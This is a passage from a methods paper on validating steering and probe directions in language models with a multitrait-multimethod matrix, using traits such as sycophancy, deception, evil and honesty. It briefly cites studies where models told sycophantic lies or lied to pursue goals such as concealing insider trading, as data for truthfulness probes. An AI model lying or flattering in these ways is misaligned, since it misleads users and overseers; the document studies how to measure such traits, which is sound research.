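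Ordinary tuning can confound facets. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a separately chosen layer for each scenario, so comparing vectors from different scenarios can also mean comparing layers. Its comparison of four ways to construct a vector avoids this by using one dataset, one cue and one layer per model.

### Choosing the traits

The choice of traits can decide the result. Formal texts and deceptive texts differ in vocabulary, situation and tone, so almost any method will produce different directions for formality and deception. Flattery and agreement with false claims are a harder test, because both please the user and researchers often call both sycophancy. If a method gives nearly the same direction for each, it has not found two separate traits, though it may have found something like "pleasing the user". Similarly, assertiveness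 looked distinct among the clinical psychology students until the comparison included talkativeness.

Researchers still need clearly different traits to help interpret the baseline. Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used either verbal or pictorial items. Scores that shared neither the subject nor the type of item still correlated .45 and .49. The cause might have been knowledge useful in both subjects, such as workshop experience, or the multiple-choice format that all the tests shared. They concluded that distinguishing these explanations would require more independent traits and more different methods, and they recommended including at least two traits, preferably two sets of traits, that should be unrelated. If a formality direction found by one method agrees with a deception direction found by another, overlap between the traits is an unlikely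 explanation, and researchers should look for something hidden that the methods share.

A matrix also needs traits of both good and bad repute. The main traits of the persona-vector pipeline (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) are all bad. The five in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) include a close pair in politeness and agreeableness, but none of them is clearly bad. To see why this matters, take $b$ (disapproved behaviour) and $f$ (prompt format) from the earlier breakdown of the sycophancy vector, and let $s$, $e$ and $h$ be the parts specific to sycophancy, evil and honesty. Then

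$$v_{\text{syc}} = s + b + f, \qquad v_{\text{evil}} = e + b + f, \qquad v_{\text{hon}} = h - b + f.$$

If the five parts are perpendicular to each other,

$$v_{\text{syc}} \cdot v_{\text{evil}} = \lVert f \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2, \qquad v_{\text{syc}} \cdot v_{\text{hon}} = \lVert f \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2.$$

With only the two bad traits, researchers know the sum of the two effects but not the size of each. Adding honesty separates them, because the average of the two products is $\lVert f \rVert^2$ and half their difference is $\lVert b \rVert^2$. This calculation is a reason to include both good and bad traits, but it can't reliably estimate the effects, because real components won't be exactly perpendicular.

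The argument works only if every direction points towards more of the trait it is named after, so researchers have to set the signs before comparing directions. This matters most for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* sets the sign at each layer by a majority vote over labelled examples, without using any other direction. Flipping a vector because it correlates negatively with another would turn a correlation of −.4 into .4, and the apparent agreement would come only from the flip.

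A strong negative correlation isn't evidence of discrimination. If an honesty direction and a deception direction have a cosine of −0.95, they measure nearly the same thing with the sign reversed. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores on refusal benchmarks tended to score low on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. They regard this pair as an exception to the poor discrimination they found elsewhere, but a single tendency to refuse could also produce this result.

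### Is a villain a trait or a method?

Suppose a model answers questions in the voice of a villain, and researchers extract a deception direction from the answers. Whether the villain is part of the trait or the method depends on what they want to measure, as it did with Campbell and Fiske's tests. Researchers who study deception want a direction that also applies to ordinary speakers, so they would treat the villain as one of several prompt sources and also use it to extract flattery and formality directions. Researchers who study personas might want a direction for villainy, and they would treat deception and flattery as two ways to elicit it.

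In an invented example, four directions represent deception and flattery, each by a villain and by an ordinary speaker. The direction for villainous deception has a cosine of 0.7 with villainous flattery, 0.5 with ordinary deception and 0.2 with ordinary flattery. If deception is the trait, the 0.7 comes from a shared method and exceeds the same-trait agreement of 0.5, so the direction fails Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. If villainy is the trait, the 0.7 is the same-trait agreement and the 0.5 comes from a shared method, so the direction passes. The 0.2 is the baseline in both cases because the two directions share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske noticed that the baseline values also stayed the baseline when they swapped traits and methods in Thorndike's data, and they took this as a reason to rely most on comparisons within the blocks that pair different methods.

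The contrast between the two sets of texts also has to match what researchers intend to measure. If the villain is part of the method, he should appear in both sets, deceiving in one and telling the truth in the other, so that subtraction removes most of what he contributes. Subtracting an honest ordinary speaker from a deceptive villain gives a direction that combines deception with villainy. To get a villainy direction, researchers would instead compare a villain with an ordinary speaker and keep the amount of deception the same.

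A method belongs in a crossed matrix only if it can be combined with every trait there. A villain persona can be combined with flattery, lying or formal writing, but combining it with evil doesn't make sense, because a villain is evil almost by definition and can hardly be kind. Researchers who want evil as a trait therefore need a different prompt source.

### Earlier uses in language-model research

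Most researchers who have applied Campbell and Fiske's framework to language models have studied the text that models produce, or scores based on it. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric version for evaluating outputs. They represent each output as a point in space and treat changes to the prompt, such as paraphrase, translation or an assigned persona, as methods. Their traits are instability, position (how close outputs are to a reference point) and coverage (whether outputs include opposing viewpoints). The cells of their matrix contain the names of metrics instead of measured correlations, so the matrix is only a plan. Instability is also an effect of the method by definition, because it means how far outputs move when the prompt changes. Changing the prompt therefore can't separate this trait from the method.

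*EviDial* (2026) reports correlations for nine depression symptoms and five protocols. Same-trait, different-method correlations average .738, and different-trait, same-method correlations average .309. Subtracting each participant's mean lowers these averages to .620 and −.069. The two averages are .84 and .51 for the Chinese data, but .55 and .05 for the English data. The same traits can therefore produce very different matrices with different participants. *EviDial* does not treat the correlations as independent confirmation of validity.

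Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* when they scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological scales, using features from a dictionary-based tool and from a tool based on a language model. Same-trait correlations between the two tools averaged only .06, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, but a correlation doesn't change when one tool gives scores that are uniformly higher or more spread out.

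They place more weight on a second analysis, which correlated the two tools' 26 scores within each post. The average correlation was .71. However, their formula uses unstandardised scores, so this agreement could arise if some scales simply receive higher scores than others on every post. This is more likely because GPT-4o filled in the scales for both tools. If it tended to give most authors high scores for benevolence and low scores for power, that would raise the agreement within posts without distinguishing one post from another.

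*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) applies the framework's logic to social measures built from text embeddings (vectors that represent texts). It calls for evidence that a measure agrees with an independent measure of the same concept and is distinct from nuisance features.

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied the framework closer to the internals of a network. They sampled neurons and features from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and built a matrix from measures of explanation quality. Measures of faithfulness, which record how much perturbing a concept changes the output, correlated about .5 with each other and between 0 and .3 with measures of readability. Faithfulness measures agreed more when they shared a way of perturbing the concept or of scoring the change, as one would expect from method variance. The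 study shows that researchers can distinguish faithfulness from readability, but it doesn't test whether a direction represents the concept it is named after.

Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity*, part of a catalogue of checks for research on circuits, covers only the convergent half of the framework. A circuit is a set of model components that together perform a task. The only trait is membership of the circuit, and the methods include analysing weights and knocking out components. The entry counts a rank correlation above .8 as strong convergence but gives no results. It also notes that the methods might agree because they share a bias.

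The nearest studies of concept directions fill only parts of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* analyses 20 concepts at every layer of three models, but only for vectors computed by difference in means. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares vectors for the same concepts in three models at matched depth. The pattern of similarities among the concepts was more consistent across models than the words that each vector promotes. This resembles Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, but with models in place of methods. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier work, including persona vectors, validated one or a few directions by their effect on the model's outputs and did not describe the geometry of a whole collection. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study of concept directions that crosses several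 traits with algorithms, prompt sources and layers, although one may exist.

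## How to measure agreement between two directions

Campbell and Fiske correlated two tests across people who had taken both. A single network provides only vectors, so researchers need a substitute for that correlation. The three candidates can give different results for the same pair of directions.

The simplest measure of agreement is the cosine between the two vectors, which shows how closely they point the same way. For the second measure, researchers run the same texts through the network, project each activation onto both directions and correlate the two lists of scores across texts, as psychologists correlate test scores across people. A high correlation means that the two directions score the texts similarly. For the third, researchers steer with each direction in turn and compare the effects on the model.

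### From cosine to correlation

The first two measures are closely related. Let $h$ be the activation for one text, $\bar h$ the average over all the texts and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. A text's score on direction $u$ differs from the average score by $u \cdot (h - \bar h)$, and its score on $v$ differs by $v \cdot (h - \bar h)$. The average product of these two deviations is the covariance of the scores, which equals $u^\top \Sigma v$. The variances are $u^\top \Sigma u$ and $v^\top \Sigma v$ by the same argument, so

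$$\text{corr}(u \cdot h,\; v \cdot h) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}.$$

The right-hand side is the covariance-weighted cosine. It has the form of an ordinary cosine but gives more weight to directions in which the texts vary more. If the texts vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the two cosines are the same.

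They can also differ completely. Suppose an activation space has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1:

| Directions | Plain cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ | $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$ | $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$ |
| $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ | $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$ | $(9 - 9)/18 = 0$ |

The first two directions are perpendicular, but they agree on the first coordinate, which supplies nine tenths of the variance in each score. The other two look nearly opposed because they have large, opposite weights on the second coordinate. The texts vary so little on that coordinate that this disagreement only cancels the agreement on the first.

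Researchers can get the same number by correlating the two lists of scores, so they don't have to estimate $\Sigma$, which is difficult with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred texts.

### A test on true and false statements

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested which cosine better predicts whether a direction found in one setting works in another. They trained linear probes on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of each response. Five of their ten datasets covered definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. Another contained sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. In an "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie. The last three came from earlier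 tests in which models lied in pursuit of a goal, such as concealing insider trading.

Ying and colleagues tested each probe on the other datasets and compared its AUROC with the cosine between that probe and the one trained on the test dataset. In a linear fit, the covariance-weighted cosine, computed with the test data's covariance, accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$). The plain cosine accounted for only 56%. It was near zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred very differently. The definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, while the sycophancy probe had only 0.60 on definitional truth. They explain that the activations varied along fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the plain cosine.

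If all ten datasets measure one trait, honesty, then these cosines measure same-trait, different-method agreement, and the methods differ only in the source of the texts. A researcher who considers sycophantic lying a separate trait would put some of these cosines in the different-trait cells of the matrix.

The 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. A probe separates the classes in its own dataset almost perfectly, so its scores there are close to the true labels. Another probe that correlates with those scores must also correlate with the labels, and AUROC measures nearly the same thing. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, turned this into a proof for balanced classes with normally distributed scores. Let $s$ be the distance between the class averages along a probe, in within-class standard deviations. If the ideal probe separates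 the classes very widely, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\cos_\Sigma$ is the weighted cosine with the ideal probe. For $s = 1$ the weighted cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC 0.76, and for $s = 2$ they are 0.71 and 0.92. Both curves flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relationship held across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93, while the plain cosine's $R^2$ fell as low as 0.06.

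The proof requires the reference direction to be close to the ideal probe. This matters for persona vectors because a difference in means may not be close to it. With difference-in-means directions, the $R^2$ fell to 0.79. The weighted cosine still equals the correlation of scores exactly, but it is a poorer guide to whether one direction can replace the other as a classifier. Simplifying the covariance is also risky. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte treated the coordinates as uncorrelated, the $R^2$ on general language benchmarks dropped from 0.936 to 0.002.

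### The choice of texts

A correlation of scores depends on the texts, just as a correlation between tests depends on the people who take them. If half the texts show approved behaviour and half show disapproved behaviour, the covariance is

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \tfrac14\, \delta \delta^\top,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance within the two halves and $\delta$ is the difference between their averages. The second term raises the correlation between any two directions that both lean towards disapproved behaviour.

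For example, suppose a sycophancy direction and an evil direction are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.5 with $\delta$. Within each half, the texts have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the halves have the same average, the scores are uncorrelated. If their averages lie six standard deviations apart along $\delta$, the correlation is $2.25/3.25 \approx 0.69$, even though the directions haven't changed. An honesty direction perpendicular to both, with a cosine of −0.5 with $\delta$, would have a correlation of −0.69 with each. Computing the correlation separately within each half brings it back to zero, so researchers should check whether their results hold when they do this or use more ordinary texts.

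Weighting by covariance can also hide disagreement about the trait. Suppose that in the earlier two-coordinate example, only the second coordinate reflects the trait, and the first reflects topic or length. Then $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ weight the trait with opposite signs, yet their scores correlate 0.8 because both directions give the first coordinate the same weight.

Traits can lie outside the directions of greatest variation. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied activations from three chat models playing 30 personas. Linear probes identified the personas with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.97, while looking up the nearest activations by plain cosine gave 0.56 to 0.77. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance made the cosine method slightly worse, but keeping ten directions derived from the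 probe improved it. These cosines compare activations rather than concept directions, but the results suggest that a measure dominated by high-variance directions may not reflect the trait. Reporting a matrix of plain cosines alongside the matrix of correlations would help reveal when this happens.

### What counts as high agreement

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the typical cosine by rotating the space until one vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other unit vector. Its $d$ squared coordinates sum to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.017.

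An above-chance cosine is therefore weak evidence that two directions agree. A cosine of 0.05 is three standard deviations above zero, but it corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees. Directions for different concepts easily exceed chance. *SHIFT* (2026) computed a nudity direction separately in two versions of the image generator Flux.1, and the two directions had an average cosine of 0.709. The comparison with a different concept gave 0.251, about 14 times the standard deviation of 0.018 for random directions.

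Random pairs of real inputs give a stricter baseline than random vectors because they contain whatever variation is common in the data. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests whether a direction, such as one for the number of objects in an image, matches the change in activations between paired images that differ in number. Its baseline uses pairs drawn at random from the same pool of images.

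The other entries in a matrix give an even more useful scale for judging a cosine. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) used recordings of ten speakers to extract difference-in-means directions for four emotions from Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli also built every direction separately from each half of the speakers. At layer 24, the angry directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, which is a reliability. Angry from one half had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise from the other, which is different-trait, same-method agreement. Because the two values are so close, the angry direction hardly distinguishes anger from surprise. For sad, the cosine between halves was 0.58 higher than its highest cosine with another emotion.

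The steering results fitted this pattern. A classifier gave speech steered towards anger a higher probability of being happy (0.33) than angry (0.18), whereas steering towards sadness worked. Kuli also found that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared when the directions no longer shared speakers, so that third is method variance.

### Directions from different layers

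Cosines between distant layers are hard to interpret because a network can represent the same concept along different directions in different layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed difference-in-means directions through the stretches of layers where a concept becomes separable. The direction at the start of a stretch had an average cosine of only 0.285 with the direction at its end. Kocielnik and colleagues avoid this problem by computing cosines within each layer and then averaging them.

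*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* directly compares vectors from different layers. In Gemma-3 12B, three vectors from different cues had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. Unrelated directions would be very unlikely to have cosines this high. A low cosine is ambiguous, because the two methods may have found different things or the network may represent the same thing differently in different layers.

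Scores on common texts don't have this problem. Researchers can project each text onto $u$ at layer $\ell$ and onto $v$ at layer $m$, then correlate the scores as before:

$$\text{corr} = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_{\ell m} v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma_\ell u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_m v}}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{\ell m}$ contains the covariances between the coordinates at one layer and those at the other. The two layers don't need to share axes, so the method can compare directions from two models of different widths.

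### Comparing steering effects

Researchers can also compare steering effects across layers by measuring them at the same later point. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) steered Qwen2.5-Math-7B at one layer at a time and recorded the average shift in the activations at the final layer. The shifts from steering at any two layers before the last had a cosine of at least 0.75. The shift from steering at the last layer had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

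Most researchers compare the model's outputs instead. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that produce both text and images. For each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, they extracted one vector from 100 pairs of texts and another from 100 pairs of edited images. This compares the same trait across different methods. They measured recovery, which is the steering success of the vector from the other medium divided by that of the vector from the same medium as the output. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text.

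Recovery depends on how good the native vector is. In the other two models, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, with average recoveries of 110% and 120%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak image vectors. Recovery also measures only the effect on the intended concept, so two vectors with different side effects could both succeed.

A fuller comparison would measure each vector's effect on several traits. Kocielnik and colleagues offer a way to put such effects on a common scale. They steer both ways along a vector, take the difference between the two outcomes, and divide it by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors of matched strength. In an invented example, one sycophancy vector changes sycophancy, evil and hallucination by 6, 1 and 0 of these units, and another changes them by 6, 5 and 4. The two vectors have the same effect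 on sycophancy, but only the first is specific to it.

The cosine between two vectors is related to their steering effects, but it can't replace a steering test. Zeng and colleagues found that text and image vectors with higher cosines transferred better. However, in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other even though steering with them had no effect on behaviour. Vectors can also have similar steering effects despite pointing in different directions.

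### Signs and averages

Averages over many pairs of directions are sensitive to sign conventions. Suppose two methods agree at 0.6 on each of two traits, but one method returns its direction for the second trait reversed. The agreements are then 0.6 and −0.6, which average to zero. Taking absolute values prevents this, but it also counts opposed directions as agreeing and gives unrelated directions a positive average. With 50 independent texts, for instance, unrelated scores have an average absolute correlation of about 0.11.

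Orienting every direction by its label helps only if the labels mean the same thing. In Ying and colleagues' study, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary truth datasets, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. True statements counted as lies in its training data, so it may have learned literal truth with the sign reversed. Averaging its results with those of normally oriented probes would make both look less informative than they are.

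### Correcting for unreliable directions

A direction also agrees poorly with others if its estimate is noisy. Each estimate is the direction that unlimited data would give plus an error from the particular sample of texts. In a high-dimensional space, errors from separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they lengthen the vectors while adding little to the dot product, which lowers the cosine. To measure this noise, researchers can split the texts in half, extract a direction from each half and compare the two (split-half reliability).

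Comparing vectors from a small sample and a larger one that contains it gives a higher cosine than comparing vectors from two separate small samples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from subsets of the data with a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most of its 36 datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9. If those 100 pairs were among the 500, the two vectors shared some of their error. In that case, under a simple model in which errors shrink as the sample grows, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference implies a cosine of only about 0.76 between vectors from two separate samples of 100 pairs.

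Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured split-half reliability for sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, one pleased and one annoyed. They chose a layer using ten topics, then repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups and compared the groups' difference-in-means directions. Activations from the final token gave these ranges across four models:

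| Language | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|
| English | .737 to .870 |
| Hausa | .589 to .762 |
| Yoruba | .101 to .399 |

Probes still predicted sentiment at the same layers. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, the Yoruba directions had a reliability of only .101, but a probe classified 62.5% of messages correctly, against 50% for guessing. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed that a new set of topics would give an almost unrelated direction.

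Researchers can adjust for this unreliability with the correction for attenuation, as with the schoolchildren's courtesy scores. The split-half value $r$ reflects only half the data, so they first convert it to a reliability for the full sample with the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$.

In the smallest Gemma 4 model, for example, Hausa texts by native writers had a split-half reliability of .703, and machine translations from English had .565. The formula raises these to .826 and .722. The two sources' directions had a cosine of .524, so the corrected agreement is

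$$\frac{.524}{\sqrt{.826 \times .722}} = \frac{.524}{.772} \approx .68.$$

Sampling error therefore explains some of the disagreement between native and translated texts, but probably not all of it.

The correction assumes that the two directions have independent errors. Said and colleagues also translated the native Hausa texts into English and back. The direction from these back-translations had a cosine of .889 with the native one. Dividing by the expected .814 gives 1.09, but a true cosine can't exceed 1. The back-translations inherited peculiarities of the original sentences, so the two directions shared errors. All fifteen comparisons with back-translated texts, across both languages, had this problem.

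The same would happen in a matrix that compares two algorithms on the same texts. Researchers can avoid it by running difference in means on one half of the texts and training the probe on the other. The cosines are then likely to be modest, because probe directions can be much less reliable than difference-in-means directions. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, the split-half reliability for English was .858 for difference in means and .516 for probe weights. The layer was chosen to favour difference in means. Even if both algorithms were estimating the same direction, their cosine across halves would be about $\sqrt{.858 \times .516} \approx .67$.

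Agreement between different traits also needs correcting, because noise makes the traits look more distinct than they are. If Kuli's surprise directions are as reliable as the anger directions, the corrected agreement between anger and surprise is $.60/.65 \approx .92$. But if the directions are very unreliable, the divisor is small and uncertain, so the corrected value can be almost anything.

A direction can be highly reliable and still capture the wrong thing. When activations were averaged over all tokens, one model's Yoruba sentiment direction at layer 2 had a split-half agreement of .943, higher than any value in the table. It also had an absolute cosine of .997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones.

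## Computing and reading the matrix

Suppose researchers want directions for sycophancy, deception and kindness, and have three sources of text for each trait: role-play, letters and transcripts of real conversations. They use the same algorithm, layer and token position throughout, so the methods differ only in the source of the texts. This design has nine trait-method units, and the researchers can build the matrix in six steps.

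1. They write down the traits, the methods and the sign of every direction before extracting anything. They choose the layer using texts that they then set aside, because picking the layer with the best matrix would make the result look better than it is.
2. For each unit, they split the texts into two halves with no topics in common and extract a direction from each half. This gives 18 directions. As a guide to how many examples this takes, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses 250 pairs per vector by default.
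3. They compare every direction from the first halves with every direction from the second halves, which gives 81 agreements. They do this once with plain cosines and once with correlations of scores on a common set of texts that played no part in the extraction.
4. They average each kind of entry separately. There are 9 reliabilities, 18 same-trait, different-method agreements, 18 different-trait, same-method agreements and 36 agreements between directions that share neither.
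5. They apply Campbell and Fiske's four criteria to the averages and then to each unit, because an average can hide a unit that fails.
6. They estimate the uncertainty of the averages and of the differences between them.

Each entry compares two estimates from different halves of the sample, so their sampling errors are independent even when two methods use the same texts. Because every estimate uses half the sample, noise lowers all four kinds of entry by about the same proportion.

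The fourth criterion, that the traits should relate to each other in the same way under every method, needs its own statistic. Marsh and colleagues use a profile similarity index, which they compute by listing the correlations between traits under each of two methods and correlating the two lists. Each list has ten correlations when there are five traits, but only three when there are three traits, and with so few the index could easily be high by chance.

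The most informative single comparison, and the main one used below, is between same-trait, different-method agreement and different-trait, same-method agreement. It shows whether two directions are more similar when they share a trait or when they share a method.

### An additive model

Stanley (1961), in *Analysis of Unreplicated Three-Way Classifications*, linked the average covariances in such data to separate sources of variation. The same reasoning works for directions. Suppose that the direction for trait $a$ and method $b$ is a sum of five parts:

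$$v_{ab} = \sqrt{g}\,G + \sqrt{t}\,T_a + \sqrt{m}\,M_b + \sqrt{i}\,I_{ab} + \sqrt{e}\,E_{ab}.$$

Each capital letter is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. $G$ is the general component, which every direction contains. $T_a$ appears in every direction for trait $a$, and $M_b$ in every direction from method $b$. $I_{ab}$ appears only in the direction for trait $a$ from method $b$. It could arise, for example, if only the sycophants in one source of texts use many exclamation marks. $E_{ab}$ is error, which changes with each new sample of texts. The five shares $g$, $t$, $m$, $i$ and $e$ add up to 1, so $v_{ab}$ also has length 1.

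The cosine between two such directions is the sum of the shares of the parts they have in common:

| Kind of entry | Parts in common | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $G$, $T_a$, $M_b$, $I_{ab}$ | $g + t + m + i$ |
| Same trait, different method | $G$, $T_a$ | $g + t$ |
| Different trait, same method | $G$, $M_b$ | $g + m$ |
| Different trait, different method | $G$ | $g$ |

The same result holds for correlations of scores if the parts are uncorrelated rather than perpendicular. Researchers can also use the averages to estimate each term. The baseline estimates $g$. Subtracting the baseline from same-trait agreement gives $t$, and subtracting it from same-method agreement gives $m$. The error $e$ is 1 minus the reliability, and $i$ is the remainder.

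In the headline comparison, the general component cancels out:

$$(g + t) - (g + m) = t - m.$$

The shared term $g$ also cancels when researchers subtract the baseline from same-trait agreement, because $(g + t) - g = t$. So neither comparison depends on how much of each direction is common to the whole matrix.

### Three invented matrices

The numbers in this table are invented to show what the cancellation can hide.

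| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, $g$ | .35 | .70 | .05 |
| Trait, $t$ | .20 | .15 | .65 |
| Method, $m$ | .25 | .05 | .10 |
| Trait-by-method, $i$ | .10 | .05 | .10 |
| Error, $e$ | .10 | .05 | .10 |
| Reliability | .90 | .95 | .90 |
| Same trait, different method | .55 | .85 | .70 |
| Different trait, same method | .60 | .75 | .15 |
| Different trait, different method | .35 | .70 | .05 |
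| Headline difference, $t - m$ | −.05 | .10 | .55 |

Case A fails the main comparison because its same-trait agreement of .55 is slightly lower than the agreement between directions that the same method produces for different traits.

Case B passes and has the highest same-trait agreement of the three, although 70% of each direction is the same in every unit. A sycophancy direction from role-play would have a cosine of .70 with a deception direction from letters, even though they share neither trait nor method. Only .15 of the .85 same-trait agreement is specific to the trait.

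Case C passes cleanly, because nearly all of its same-trait agreement is specific to the trait.

Readers can't detect the problem in Case B from the size of the headline difference. A matrix with $g = .05$, $t = .20$ and $m = .10$ would have the same difference of .10, from agreements of .25 and .15. Researchers should therefore report the baseline next to the headline comparison.

Schmitt and Stults work through a real example that resembles Case A. In a study by King and colleagues, five raters scored people's job performance on four dimensions. Ratings of the same dimension by different raters correlated .42, ratings of different dimensions by the same rater correlated .52, and the baseline was .29. The model gives a general share of .29, a trait share of .13 and a method share of .23.

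Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, provide two kinds of entry for actual directions. They extracted vectors for six occupations, including a corporate lawyer, a law professor and a cashier, from two chat models. For each occupation they built one vector from 15 questions in its own field and another from 75 questions outside it. In both models, vectors for the same occupation agreed well across the two sets of questions, but the baselines were very different:

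| Model | Same role, different questions | Different role, different questions | Implied $g$ | Implied $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | .79 | .37 | .37 | .42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | .77 | .55 | .55 | .22 |

The two models look equally good on the same-role figures alone, but the role-specific share in Llama is about half that in Qwen. These estimates are rough, partly because the two sets of questions used the same role prompt and the same judge, so they are barely different methods. The outside questions for an athlete also include the lawyer's own questions, which may raise the baseline. Estimating $m$ would require cosines between different roles on the same set of questions.

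### Uncertainty with few traits and few methods

A permutation test can check whether same-trait agreement exceeds the baseline by more than chance would explain. Researchers shuffle the trait labels within each method, recompute same-trait agreement for every arrangement, and compare the real value with the results. With three traits, there are $3! = 6$ ways to label the directions from one method. Shuffling every method in the same way doesn't change the agreement, so one method can keep its labels. With three methods, the other two give $(3!)^2 = 36$ distinct arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or about .028. Two methods would give only six arrangements and a minimum p-value of about .17. Five traits and three methods give 14,400 arrangements, which is another reason to include more traits.

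This test only checks whether $t$ is above zero. It doesn't assess method variance, because shuffling labels within a method keeps the same pairs of directions and so leaves the average of the different-trait, same-method entries unchanged. With enough traits, Case A would pass the test easily and still fail the headline comparison. Schmitt and Stults describe an alternative by Hubert and Baker that shuffles the labels of all the units together. It allows far more arrangements, but its null hypothesis is that neither traits nor methods matter, and a strong method effect alone makes that false.

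Researchers also need to know how far the result depends on their choice of prompts, traits and methods. Resampling the prompts covers only the first of these, and a large psychological dataset shows how much that can miss. Marsh and colleagues analysed data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, with measures of self-concept, intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement in each of five school subjects, which take the place of methods. Same-trait agreement across subjects averaged .43, agreement between different traits in the same subject averaged .39, and the baseline was .15. The difference of .04 between the first two averages has a standard error of about .005, so the data appear to pass the test by a small but reliable margin.

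But achievement behaves differently from the other four traits. Students who do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, with correlations of .68 to .82, while achievement in a subject is almost unrelated to extrinsic motivation in that subject (.02). Without achievement, the published correlations average .35 for the same trait and .55 for the same subject, so removing one of the five traits reverses the headline difference, to −.20. A standard error based on thousands of students does not measure this sensitivity to the choice of traits.

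Researchers should resample traits and methods as well as prompts. The usual bootstrap, which draws traits at random with replacement, works badly with only three traits. One draw in nine would contain the same trait three times and have no different-trait pairs. If a trait came up twice, researchers would also have to avoid counting its two copies as different traits. Leaving out one trait or one method at a time is simpler, and takes six recalculations for three traits and three methods. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies this kind of check to a set of AI models, removing each model in turn.

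### Subtracting the average direction

When $g$ is large, it is tempting to subtract the average direction and build the matrix from what is left. This makes the traits look distinct whether or not they are. Take the directions for $T$ traits from one method and subtract their average from each. The results, $w_1, \dots, w_T$, must sum to zero. If they all have length $L$ and their average cosine with each other is $c$, then

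$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_a w_a \Big\rVert^2 = T L^2 + T(T-1)L^2 c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{T-1}.$$

After the subtraction, the average cosine between different traits is −.5 for three traits, −.25 for five and −.125 for nine, whatever the traits are. So a negative average is not evidence that the traits oppose each other.

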